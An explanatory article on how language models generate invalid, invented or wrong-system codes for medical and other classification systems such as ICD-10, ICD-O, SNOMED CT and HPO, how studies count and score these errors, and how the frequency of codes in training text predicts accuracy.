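# Invalid and invented codes: how language models fail on classification systems they know poorly

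## What code systems are and how a language model writes a code

A code system is a published, versioned list that gives each concept in a field one identifier. Hospitals use such lists for diagnoses, statistical offices for occupations and customs authorities for goods. The codes are used mostly for counting: two doctors may describe the same type of tumour in different words, but a shared code lets a registry count both cases together. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes matching texts to codes in hospitals as still mostly manual, slow and expensive. A large language model will also assign codes on request, but it sometimes returns a code that is not in any list.

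Suppose a German cancer registry asks a model for the code for "adenocarcinoma of the upper lobe of the lung" in ICD-10-GM, the German version of the International Classification of Diseases. The correct code is C34.1. The wrong answers below are illustrations, and the example of a retired code uses a separate request.

| Answer | Kind of failure | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "A malignant tumour of the lung" | Unparseable answer | It contains nothing that looks like a code |
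| C34.1/3 | Malformed code | ICD-10-GM codes have no slash |
| C34.5 | Nonexistent code | The format is right, but no release lists it |
| 8140/3 | Wrong-system code | It is a real code from ICD-O, a separate classification for tumours |
| Z68.1, for an adult with a body mass index of 19 in the American version | Retired code | It was valid until the end of September 2026 |
| C34.3 | Valid but wrong code | It stands for the lower lobe |

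Every answer in the table except C34.3 is an invalid output, meaning that it is not a current code of the system requested. C34.1/3 and C34.5 are also invented codes, because they belong to no system. C34.3 is a valid code but the wrong one for this patient.

The ICD-10 code Z68.1 used to cover every adult body mass index of 19.9 or less. According to Norwood's company summary of the update, *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*, two narrower codes, Z68.18 and Z68.19, replaced it on October 1, 2026. HCC Buddy, a vendor of coding tools, counts 30 American codes that stopped being billable that day. Half of them were removed, but the rest remain in the code book as headings, so a careless lookup can still find a code that is no longer billable.

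### The anatomy of the codes

ICD-10, which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes, is organised as a tree. In the German version, 22 chapters divide into blocks, blocks into three-character categories, and most categories into subcodes of four or five characters, according to *Structure of Tabular list* from BfArM, the German federal institute for drugs and medical devices. A coder can therefore read C34.1 from left to right. The code is in the chapter on neoplasms (C00 to D48), C34 is the category for malignant tumours of the bronchus and lung, and the final 1 means the upper lobe. The National Cancer Institute's *ICD-O and ICD* lists six subcodes for the lung: 0 for the main bronchus, 1 to 3 for the upper, middle and lower lobes, 8 for an overlapping tumour and 9 for an unspecified site. The digits 4 to 7 are unused, so C34.5 is not a valid code. According to BfArM's *Category and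 Code*, the fourth and fifth characters can run from 0 to 9, but a category need not use every value.

The printed list of codes differs slightly from the list of permitted codes. ICD-10-GM leaves some codes for the coder to assemble. For example, T08 is a fracture of the spine, and a coder adds a 1 for an open fracture to get T08.1, which the book does not list. The book also prints categories that have subcodes, and these categories are not acceptable answers themselves. Software that checks a model's output needs a list that includes the assembled codes and leaves out these categories.

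National versions differ in content and format. The American version, ICD-10-CM, derives from WHO's ICD-10. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) apply from October 2026 to September 2027 and include rules for a seventh character. German codes have at most five characters, so a correct American code can be malformed in Germany. The American list has about 78,000 codes in the edition that Yu describes. Germany issues a new version every calendar year, and the current one is 2026, according to BfArM's *ICD-10-GM*. WHO no longer updates ICD-10 regularly, according to *ICD-10-GM 2026*, a briefing from KBV, the German association of statutory health insurance physicians.

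ICD-O, the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, codes a tumour on two axes. Topography gives the site, with codes from C00.0 to C80.9. Morphology gives the tissue type in four digits and, after a slash, the tumour's behaviour in a fifth. WHO's *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, 3rd Edition (ICD-O-3)* puts the morphology range at 8000/0 to 9989/3. The registry's case is therefore C34.1 plus 8140/3 in ICD-O. In ICD-10, the word "adenocarcinoma" has almost no effect on the code. *Basic Differences*, a training page on the two systems, notes that an adenocarcinoma and a squamous cell carcinoma of the lung get the same ICD-10 code.

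ICD-O took its topography codes from ICD-10's codes for malignant tumours, so the two systems look alike, but they work differently. *Coding Primary Site and Tumour Morphology* (Dimitrova, 2018) compares how they code a lung tumour. ICD-10 uses D14.3 if the tumour is benign, D02.2 if it is in situ (malignant but not yet invasive), C34.9 if it is invasive and C78.0 if it has spread there from elsewhere. ICD-O uses C34.9 for the site in all four cases and changes only the behaviour digit, giving 8000/0, 8000/2, 8000/3 and 8000/6 respectively. Melanoma of the skin has its own category in ICD-10, C43, but falls under C44 in ICD-O, while C42, for blood and bone marrow, exists only in ICD-O. A model that answers an ICD-10 request with C42.1 has therefore given a real code from the wrong system, although it looks like a nonexistent code.

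Coders may also assemble morphology codes that ICD-O does not print, by changing the behaviour digit to match the pathologist's report. Dimitrova gives the example of 8075/2, built from the printed 8075/3 for an in-situ tumour. Topography codes are more regular, but many strings in their range are unused. Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues extracted 400 distinct topography codes from the German edition for *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025). The range C00.0 to C80.9 has room for 810 four-character strings, so at best about half of the strings that look right are real.

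SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with hundreds of thousands of concepts, builds its codes differently. SNOMED International's *Knowledge Representation* gives 22298006 as the code for a heart attack. The last digit, 6, is a check digit. The 00 before it is the partition identifier, which shows what type of thing the code identifies, and the remaining 22298 is the item number. In SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier*, 00 means a concept from the international release, and 10 means a concept from an extension, which is a supplement maintained by a national body or a company. Extension codes also contain a seven-digit namespace for the organisation that issued them. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* includes 1290989121103, which consists of item number 129, namespace 0989121, partition identifier 10 and check digit 3.

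The digits 22298 in the SNOMED CT code for a heart attack don't indicate the heart. SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* states that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its digits, which makes the code an opaque identifier. SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits* explains that item numbers usually follow the arbitrary order in which editors added the concepts. HL7's *ValueSet MyocardialInfarction* lists a narrower kind of heart attack, acute infarction of the basal-lateral wall, under 282006, a number far from its parent's. In ICD-10, by contrast, a code that differs from C34.1 only in the last digit still falls within the lung category.

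The check digit is the only part of the identifier determined by the rest. The Verhoeff algorithm computes it from the preceding digits, so only one of the ten possible final digits is correct for any given beginning. 22298007 ends in the wrong digit, and a program can detect that without looking the code up in the catalogue. According to SNOMED International's *Check-digit*, the purpose is to catch human errors in typing and transcription.

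The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which lists signs of disease, and the Gene Ontology (GO), which lists what genes do, also use opaque serial numbers with no check digit, such as HP:0001250 for a seizure. O*NET-SOC, the American list of occupations, is closer to ICD-10 because its codes contain the hierarchy. In 15-2051.00, the code for data scientists, 15 is the major group, 15-2 the minor group, 15-205 the broad occupation and 15-2051 the detailed occupation (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025, *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*). The full eight-digit codes distinguish 1,016 occupations.

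### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, some as short as one character and some as long as a word. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole code is the product of these steps:

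p(code | text) = p(token₁ | text) × p(token₂ | text, token₁) × … × p(tokenₙ | text, token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model splits C34.1 into the tokens "C", "34", "." and "1" (the split varies between models and can itself cause errors) and gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.60. The probability of producing the whole code is the product, about 0.52. Of the remaining 0.40 at the last step, say 0.32 falls on the other digits that the lung category uses and 0.08 on the digits 4 to 7, which it doesn't use. Drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities will then produce a valid but wrong lung code about 28% of the time and a nonexistent one about 7% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to other codes. Always choosing the most probable token avoids the random draw, but the code will still be invalid if the most probable digit is one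 that the category lacks.

Training does not directly teach the model which codes exist either. Lenz and colleagues trained their models with the usual measure of error for next-token prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.60, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.40 goes to 9, which would complete the valid code C34.9, or to 5, which would complete the nonexistent C34.5. Over many examples the probability of C34.5 should still fall, since it never appears in the catalogue, but it does not reach exactly zero.

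A classifier for the same job scores every code on a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score. Lenz and colleagues found 809 distinct tumour codes in the German alphabetical index of diagnoses, so a classifier built on that index would compute 809 scores for each text. It could not return C34.5, which would have no score. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast for SNOMED CT between a classifier, which selects from a fixed set, and a generator, which constructs the identifier token by token. Ordinary generation has no step that compares the finished string with the catalogue. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed code, has to be added.

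A fixed list protects only against invented codes, and any errors in the list can carry over into the output. Born and colleagues tested the commercial service Amazon Comprehend Medical alongside the language models. None of its identifiers was malformed, but about 3.5% were inactive in the current American edition, and it mixed in codes from 14 different extensions. A classifier also needs new training, or at least a new list, when the catalogue changes.

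Free generation does not always go wrong, either. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model that Lenz and colleagues tested, gave an uninterpretable answer to 38% of requests for an ICD-10 code before any further training, though the 20-token limit may have cut some of those answers off. The same model gave no uninterpretable answers when asked whether a text described a tumour diagnosis. It generated text just as freely in that task, but the question needed only a yes or a no, while a request for a code has hundreds of possible answers.

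### Which errors software can catch

All of these failures occur in practice, including with strong models. Born and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for SNOMED CT identifiers for phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup, between 11% and 19% of the identifiers did not exist in the American edition. Most of the malformed identifiers had a wrong check digit. Others were real codes from LOINC, a system for laboratory tests, which GPT-5.2 tended to use despite being asked for SNOMED CT. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it sometimes gave 787-2, the LOINC code for that measure, and sometimes 33728-7, which is wrong in meaning as well as system because it is the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

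Some of these errors are harder to find than others. A format rule or a check digit exposes a malformed code. Finding a nonexistent or retired code requires a lookup in the current release, and telling an invented code from one that belongs to another system requires checking other catalogues as well. Extension codes in SNOMED CT are harder to catch because they are real and pass the check digit; Born and colleagues call them a particularly subtle error, easy to miss unless one is looking for them. Still, all these checks are routine to program, and registries ran such checks long before language models existed. Znaor, Rous and Ferlay, in *Classification and coding*, describe how the International Agency for Research on Cancer, WHO's cancer agency, converted the data it received to ICD-O-3 so that it could apply the same validity checks to all of it.

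C34.3 for an upper-lobe tumour passes all of these tests. Software can catch a few valid but wrong codes by checking other fields in the record, such as a prostate cancer code on a woman's file, but the lobe appears only in the diagnosis text. Lenz and colleagues give the same reason for reporting invalid answers separately from accuracy. A program can flag an answer that it cannot parse and send it to a person, whereas a well-formed wrong code may go straight into the database. Yu's system separates codes that are not in ICD-10 (Type I errors) from codes that exist but lack support in the patient's record (Type II errors). Checking against the code list removes all Type I errors. For Type II errors, Yu adds tests for supporting evidence, negation, timing and mutually exclusive diagnoses, and describes them as heuristics that reduce such errors but offer no guarantee.

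## How invalid and invented codes are counted

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) benchmarked the errors that models make when asked for medical codes. Studies in this field define an error in very different ways. Some count an answer as valid if it contains something shaped like a code, while others look the code up in a catalogue. The same model can therefore have an invalid rate near zero in one study and a high one in another.

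### Four tests of a code

The loosest test is a pattern match, in which a program searches the model's answer for text that fits a regular expression, a description of a pattern of characters. For example, `C\d\d\.\d` matches a capital C, two digits, a full stop and one more digit. It matches C34.1 in "The code is C34.1" and nothing in "A malignant tumour of the lung". It also matches the nonexistent C34.5, because the pattern doesn't specify which digits are valid in the lung category.

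Lenz and colleagues counted an answer as valid if simple regular expressions could map it to a code, and invalid otherwise. Under that rule, C34.5 is a valid answer to the question about the upper-lobe tumour. It lowers exact accuracy but raises partial accuracy, because its first three characters are right.

A poorly written search pattern can cause a malformed code to be counted as correct. A program that accepts a match anywhere in the answer will extract C34.1 from C34.1/3 and mark it correct if C34.1 is the expected code. A program that takes the first match will extract C34.3 from "not C34.3 but C34.1", even though the model's answer was C34.1.

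A format check is stricter because it compares the whole string with all the system's format rules, including length, permitted characters and any check digit. C34.1/3 fails, and so does a SNOMED CT number with a wrong check digit. How much this catches depends on the system. In most of Born and colleagues' settings, more than 99% of the nonexistent SNOMED CT identifiers had a wrong check digit. ICD-10 has no check digit, so the nonexistent code C34.5 passes.

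A well-formed code is easy to mistake for a real one. In the hardest experiment of *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (2024), models received lists that mixed intact codes with altered ones, and had to respond only to the real ones. The sample query drops the full stop from one code, giving A1203, and ends another in a letter, giving A12.0Z. ICD-10 has no category A12 (the list jumps from A09 to A15), so at least in this printed example, none of the codes is real, including intact ones such as A12.01.

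The only way to tell whether a code exists is to look it up in a named release. Yu looks up every code in the official American codebook, though the paper calls this step "format verification". *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a benchmark on the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), checks whether each code is valid and whether it was among the search results in the model's prompt. A real code that the search did not return passes only the first check. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, looked up terms on the ontology's website. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, remove malformed and invalid codes from the output before computing any score.

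Under the strictest test, a code is valid only if it is active and usable. SNOMED CT releases keep withdrawn concepts and mark them as inactive, so a plain lookup still finds them. When Born and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole discharge summaries, 19.5% of the distinct identifiers it produced were missing from the release, and another 4.6% were present but inactive. Under this test, 24.1% were invalid. A lookup also finds bare categories in ICD-10-GM, such as C34, although they are not usable codes. American coders call a code that passes this test billable.

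| Study | Code system | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lenz and colleagues | ICD-10-GM, ICD-O topography | Whether a regular expression can map the answer to a code |
| *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* | ICD and others | Whether the model responds only to the real codes in a mixed list |
| Yu | ICD-10-CM | Whether the code is in the official codebook |
| *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* | ICPC-2 | Whether the code is valid; separately, whether it was among the search results |
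| Zhong and colleagues | HPO | Whether the website lists the term; separately, whether the identifier belongs to it |
| Born and colleagues | SNOMED CT | Whether the identifier is in the American release of March 1, 2025; separately, whether it breaks a format rule or is inactive |
| Wang and colleagues | ICD-9-CM, ICD-10-CM | How well the codes match the reference set, after a parser has removed invalid ones |

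### The density of a code space

A pattern match does more damage in some systems than in others. The reason is density, the share of well-formed strings that are real codes:

density = codes in the release ÷ strings that fit the format

The German catalogue has 400 ICD-O topography codes. Dividing this by the 810 possible strings gives a density of 49%. The 400 may include three-character headings such as C34. If it includes all 70 of them, 330 four-character codes remain and the density is 41%.

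Density is also the chance that a randomly chosen well-formed string is a real code. A program that printed random well-formed strings in this range would produce an existing code between 41% and 49% of the time. The chance is very different in systems with long serial numbers.

| System | Well-formed strings | Listed codes | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-O topography | 810 | 330 to 400 | 41% to 49% |
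| HPO (seven digits) | 10 million | About 18,000 | 0.18%, or 1 in 550 |
| O*NET-SOC (eight digits) | 100 million | 1,016 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The same validity rate therefore means different things in different systems. A model that gets 45% valid codes in ICD-O topography has done no better than chance, but one that gets 45% valid identifiers in HPO must have memorised many of them. Density also affects how many nonexistent codes a pattern match accepts. If a model guessed well-formed codes at random, all of them would pass the match, but 51% to 59% would not exist in ICD-O topography and 99.8% would not exist in HPO.

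Models don't guess at random over the whole range. A more realistic case is a model that gets the category right and guesses the last digit. In the lung category, six of the ten possible last digits are in use, so this model would produce a real code 60% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. A fair baseline lies somewhere between the share of possible codes in use within a category and the share in use across the whole system, but it is hard to say where for any given model.

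### Accuracy among valid answers and among all answers

A study that has identified the invalid answers must decide whether to keep them in the denominator when it computes accuracy. If r is the share of invalid answers, the two versions are related by

accuracy among all answers = accuracy among valid answers × (1 − r)

Born and colleagues report accuracy both with and without invalid identifiers. When the phrases to code were already marked in the text, Claude Opus 4.6 was right for 52.4% of its identifiers that exist and 45.3% of all its identifiers. The difference matches its invalid rate of 13.6%, since multiplying 52.4% by the remaining 86.4% gives 45.3%.

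Calculating accuracy among all answers instead of only valid ones can reverse a conclusion. Lenz and colleagues use only valid answers in their main results, where fine-tuning appears to have made Qwen3-32B worse at finding the right topography category. The table adds accuracy among all answers, computed with the formula. The middle column comes from a supplementary test in which the model without fine-tuning saw five worked examples in its prompt.

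| Qwen3-32B, ICD-O topography | Untrained | Untrained, five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers | 22.18% | 4.64% | 0.42% |
| Partial accuracy, valid answers | 72.24% | 70.93% | 58.61% |
| Partial accuracy, all answers | 56.2% | 67.6% | 58.4% |
| Exact accuracy, valid answers | 20.29% | 21.87% | 26.05% |
| Exact accuracy, all answers | 15.8% | 20.9% | 25.9% |

After fine-tuning, partial accuracy falls by almost 14 percentage points among valid answers but rises by about 2 among all answers. The measure based on valid answers compares different sets of questions, because the model's 72.24% before fine-tuning leaves out more than a fifth of its answers. If those were mostly hard cases, the figure overstates the model's accuracy. Lenz and colleagues warn that readers must consider the two numbers together, and they provide the accuracy among all answers in an interactive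 supplement.

The right measure depends on the purpose. If a registry sends every invalid answer to a person, it needs the accuracy among valid answers to know how far it can trust the rest. To know how much work the model saves, it needs the accuracy among all answers. However, a registry can only set aside the invalid answers that its own test catches. A pattern match, for example, would leave the invented code C34.5 among the trusted answers.

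### Answers cut short and codes dropped

With five examples in the prompt (middle column of the table), the untrained model reaches a partial accuracy of 67.6% among all answers, compared with 58.4% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model is still better in exact accuracy. The examples were random entries from the ICD-O catalogue, so they can have taught the model little about the tumour in question and mainly showed it what an answer should look like.

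Some answers may have counted as invalid because they were cut off. Lenz and colleagues stopped every answer after 20 tokens. They asked the untrained models to be brief, but a model that began with a polite sentence could reach the limit before it got to the code. The pattern match then found nothing and the answer counted as invalid, although the model might otherwise have given the right code. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's invalid answers on ICD-10 were apparently errors of format, since five examples cut them from 38% to 11% while exact accuracy among valid answers rose only from 1.4% to 2.7%.

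Length cannot explain everything, because most of the invalid ICD-O answers were morphology codes or invented mixtures of morphology and topography codes. The five examples would have helped with those too by showing what a topography code looks like. But on ICD-10, examples raised Mistral NeMo's invalid rate from 3% to 16%. The cleanest way to separate the causes is to record which answers reached the token limit and run those again with a higher limit.

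Parsers, the programs that extract codes from a model's answer, can also make a model look better than it is. The parser Wang and colleagues use reads only the codes between two markers, merges duplicates and discards malformed or invalid codes. Wang and colleagues then compare the remaining codes with those that human coders assigned. Precision is the share of the remaining codes that are correct, recall is the share of the correct codes that the model found, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

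Suppose a discharge summary has ten correct codes, and a model returns twelve: eight correct ones, two valid but wrong ones and two invented ones. Recall is 80% whether or not the parser keeps the invented codes. If it keeps them, precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and F1 is 73%. If it drops them, they don't lower the model's score, so precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and F1 is also 80%.

Dropping invalid codes before scoring is reasonable, since any sensible hospital system would do the same before storing them. But the resulting score measures the model and the filter together, so a reader can't tell from it how often the model invents codes. Wang and colleagues also use F1 as the reward when they train models by reinforcement learning (further training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely). From their description of the parser, an invented code listed alongside valid ones would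 not lower that reward either.

The markers have the opposite effect, because a correct code outside them counts as missing, which lowers recall. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason untrained models score so badly in their tests, along with invalid codes and a lack of coding knowledge. Readers cannot tell from a low F1 alone how much each of these contributes.

### Counting outputs or counting distinct codes

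Suppose a model produces 100 codes, of which 85 are real and 15 are invented. The real ones cover only 20 distinct codes, while the invented ones are all different. The rate per output is 15 out of 100, or 15%. The rate per distinct code is 15 out of 35, or 43%. Born and colleagues call these the micro-averaged and macro-averaged hallucination rates.

If the model had instead invented one code and repeated it 15 times, the rate per output would still be 15%, but the rate per distinct code would be 1 out of 21, or 5%. A single correction would fix all 15 errors. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 read whole discharge summaries, their rates per output were close, at 12.2% and 13.6%, but their rates per distinct identifier differed much more, at 19.5% and 42.2%.

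The rate per output better predicts how many entries in a database will be bad. The rate per distinct code shows how varied the inventions are, but it also depends on how much text the model processes. With twice as much text, the model in the first example might produce 170 outputs with real codes and 30 with invented ones. The real outputs might cover only 24 distinct codes, because common diagnoses recur, while the 30 invented codes might all be different. The rate per output would still be 15%, but the rate per distinct code would rise from 43% to 56%. Rates per distinct code are therefore not comparable between studies of different sizes, even if the model is the same.

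Most coding research uses "macro" in another sense. Wang and colleagues compute an F1 for each code in their list and average them, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. An invented code is not in the list and has no F1, so a model could produce hundreds of them and still have a good macro F1.

Neither rate measures the share of patient records that contain an error. If each record needs ten codes and each code independently has a 5% chance of being invalid, about 40% of records (1 − 0.95¹⁰) contain at least one invalid code.

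### The release used as the reference

Whether a code counts as valid depends on the list it is checked against, and lists change. Z68.1, for example, was a current American code until the end of September 2026. For old records, the fair reference is the release in force when a person coded them. Lenz and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing only on diagnoses from 2023 and 2024, with training data from the 2024 catalogue.

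Whether a real code counts as a hallucination also depends on the list used to check it. Born and colleagues used the American edition of SNOMED CT, which combines the international release with the American extension. Real codes from the British health service's extension or from LOINC are not in that edition, so they count as hallucinations under the study's definition.

Mismatched lists may also explain an odd result in Yu's study, where 6% to 18% of the codes from the neural baselines were missing from the codebook. The baselines include ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, which normally work as classifiers, so they could return a nonexistent code only if their own list contained one. The hospital data came with codes from ICD-9, the previous revision, and Yu converted them to ICD-10-CM with official mapping tables, in which only 24% of the mappings are exact. Some of the missing codes may have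 come from that conversion or from a difference between releases, though the study does not establish this.

The same study ran GPT-4 both with random token sampling and without it (temperature 0). Even at temperature 0, 9% of the model's codes were not in the codebook. An invalid rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the temperature.

### Real identifiers on the wrong terms

An identifier can pass all four tests and still belong to a different term. If a model answers "scoliosis, HP:0001250", the term and the identifier are both real, but HP:0001250 means seizure.

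To look for this kind of error, Zhong and colleagues showed 27 published photographs of patients with rare diseases to ChatGPT-4o and two open models, the 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They asked the models to name the most obvious signs in each photograph as HPO terms and give the identifiers. They then checked whether the HPO website listed each term and whether its identifier was correct.

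| Model | Terms produced | Incorrect identifier | Fabricated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 117 | 67 (57%) | 40 (34%) |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 63 | 62 (98%) | 26 (41%) |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 56 | 46 (82%) | 18 (32%) |

The columns for fabricated terms and incorrect identifiers overlap for both Llama models, since they add up to more than the number of terms. Only one of the smaller model's terms had a correct identifier, so at least 25 of its 26 fabricated terms must also be among the 62 with incorrect identifiers. For ChatGPT-4o, the overlap is uncertain. If no term had both errors, 107 of its 117 terms (91%) were faulty. If all 40 fabricated terms are also among the 67 with incorrect identifiers, 67 terms (57%) were faulty, and 27 of those were real terms with the wrong identifier. The second reading seems more likely, because a term that does not exist can hardly have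 a correct identifier, and the smaller Llama model's results fit it.

The table still doesn't show how many identifiers were invented, because "fabricated" describes the term, and an incorrect identifier may be either a nonexistent number or the number of another sign. The researchers worked in Chinese, so a few fabricated terms may have been loose wordings of real ones. The sample was also small, at 27 pictures, and the researchers treated these error rates as a secondary observation.

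Zhong and colleagues consider the incorrect identifiers fairly harmless, because an accurate name is enough for the diagnostic software that uses HPO terms. That holds if the software, or a person, uses the name, but a database that stores only the identifier would record a seizure for the patient with scoliosis. If the model is asked for both the name and the identifier, a program can look up the identifier's official name and flag the answer if the model gave a different one. In ICD-10, the same check would catch "C34.3, upper lobe" but miss "C34.3, lower lobe" for the same patient, because the name and code agree even though both are wrong.

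## Which codes a model has memorised

Nobody can work out an opaque identifier from the name of the term it stands for. The Gene Ontology's identifier for kidney development, for example, is GO:0001822. A model can give such an identifier reliably only if it has memorised the name and number together from its training text. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) has roughly 19,000 identifiers, so a random guess would almost never be right.

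Other codes require less memorisation. In ICD-10, a model that knows the category has to recall only the last digit or two of the code. Gene symbols are often abbreviations of the gene's name, such as TP53 for tumour protein p53, so a model can sometimes construct a symbol it has rarely seen.

If a model relies on memory for opaque identifiers, it should do better on pairs that appeared more often in its training text. Researchers usually can't see that text, so they estimate frequencies from other sources, and the result depends a lot on what they count.

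### How often the pair appears on the web

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) asked four models for a concept's identifier given its name, with no examples and at temperature 0. The concepts came from GO, ICD-10, Uberon (an ontology of animal anatomy) and Wikidata (a general knowledge base). The models were Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had the highest accuracy on all four systems. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

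| System | Names tested | Right identifier (GPT-4) | Different identifiers produced | Share of wrong answers that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 37.5% | 6,633 | 30.2% |
| GO | 42,854 | 12.7% | 12,308 | 7.6% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 1.3% | 2,971 | 15.9% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.7% | 15,539 | 15.1% |

The researchers chose systems whose identifiers they considered unrelated to the names. ICD-10 doesn't quite fit that description, because a model that knows a disease's category can get most of the code right. They also tested only the shorter ICD-10 codes, which stand for less specific diseases. Both the category structure and the use of shorter codes probably raised the ICD-10 score.

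GPT-4's mistakes on GO are more surprising, because only 8% of its wrong answers were invented and the other 92% were real identifiers of other concepts. A random seven-digit number would be a real GO identifier about once in 230 tries. Chance matches are more common than that because GO's numbers bunch together in a few ranges, but GPT-4 had apparently memorised many GO numbers without reliably attaching them to the right names. The weakest model, Pythia, produced only 30 different identifiers for 15,543 Uberon names.

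To test the frequency explanation, Bombieri and colleagues searched Google for pages containing both the exact name and the exact identifier. They sorted the GO and ICD-10 pairs into 50 groups, from the rarest to the most common, and compared the groups' average accuracy. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.98 on GO and 0.92 on ICD-10, where 1 would mean accuracy rises with every step up in frequency. In some of the most common GO groups, GPT-4 got every identifier right.

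The correlations are this high partly because they compare group averages. Suppose a model gets 10%, 20% and 30% of answers right in three successive groups. The correlation across groups is perfect, yet most answers are wrong even in the best group, and frequency doesn't show which ones. So the result is good evidence of a trend but a poor guide to whether a model will get a particular code right.

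Google hits are also only a proxy for training data. Pythia allows a closer check because its developers disclosed that its training data included PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The number of PubMed pages with a given GO pair correlated at 0.87 with Pythia's accuracy, again across groups. Of the 15,543 Uberon identifiers, 15,494 do not appear in PubMed, and Pythia's accuracy on Uberon was zero to four decimal places.

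### Common names with rare identifiers

A concept can be common in print even when its identifier almost never appears. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) counted concepts and identifiers separately in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. They then asked GPT-4 for identifiers in HPO and in the part of GO that covers cell components. For about 4,000 proteins, they asked for both the gene symbol, which usually resembles the protein's name, and the opaque accession number from UniProt, a protein database.

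| Code requested | Average count of the name | Average count of the code | Right answers | Correlation of accuracy with code count | Correlation of accuracy with name count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO identifier | 22,255 | 1 | 8% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| GO identifier | 72,887 | 17 | 33% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| UniProt accession number | 19,016 | 29 | 46% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Gene symbol | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

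For the three opaque systems, accuracy can be predicted from how often a code appears in the archive, but hardly at all from how often its name does. The name of an average HPO term appears more than 22,000 times, but its identifier appears about once. GPT-4's training data therefore probably contained a great deal about most of these signs of disease but very little that linked them to their identifiers.

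The correlation of about 0.3 is hard to compare with Bombieri and colleagues' 0.98, because it concerns single terms instead of group averages and uses raw counts, which a few very common identifiers dominate. Do and colleagues also report a measure that depends only on the order of the counts. Given one GO term that GPT-4 got right and one that it got wrong, the term it got right has the more common identifier about 90% of the time. For HPO the figure is 83%.

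Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, extended the test to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms for cell components. GPT-4o found the right identifier for 8.8% of the HPO terms and 17.8% of the GO terms, and Llama for 9.3% and 16.7%. Hier and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of success from several predictors at once. They used nine:

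- how often the term appears in PubMed Central
- how often the identifier appears there
- how many annotations use the term (an annotation links an HPO term to a disease, or a GO term to a protein)
- whether the term has no annotations at all
- the length of the term
- whether the identifier's seven digits begin with 000
- how varied the characters in the identifier are
- whether the term is at the end of a branch
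- how deep it is in the hierarchy

In HPO, the number of annotations and the leading zeros had the largest positive weights, and having no annotations had the largest negative one. In GO, the identifier count and the number of annotations had the most weight. Term length and position in the hierarchy contributed little in either system. The exact ranking in HPO is uncertain because annotation counts and identifier counts are correlated (0.56), which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

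The regression correctly predicted whether an HPO answer was right or wrong in 93% to 95% of cases, but always predicting failure would be correct about 91% of the time. Splitting the terms by whether they have annotations is more informative. About 40% of HPO terms and 54% of GO terms have none, and the models found the right identifier for only 0.3% and 0.4% of these. The overall scores imply that they got about 15% of the annotated HPO terms right and a little under 40% of the annotated GO terms. Annotation is therefore nearly necessary for a correct answer, although the models still missed most annotated terms.

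A model's measured accuracy on a whole system thus depends heavily on how many obscure terms the test includes. GPT-4 got 33% of GO identifiers right in the earlier study, nearly twice GPT-4o's score in the later one, but the later list was more than twice as long, and more than half of its terms were unused.

### Frequency in hospital notes

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a SNOMED CT concept occurs in 100,000 discharge summaries and how often models invent codes for it. This need not contradict the frequency explanation, because discharge summaries contain the word "hypertension", not its SNOMED CT number. The count therefore measures how often the concept occurs in clinical text, not how often its code occurs in training data. In Do and colleagues' tests, how often the name occurred barely predicted accuracy either. Born and colleagues also measured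 a different outcome, since they counted only invented codes here, not all wrong ones.

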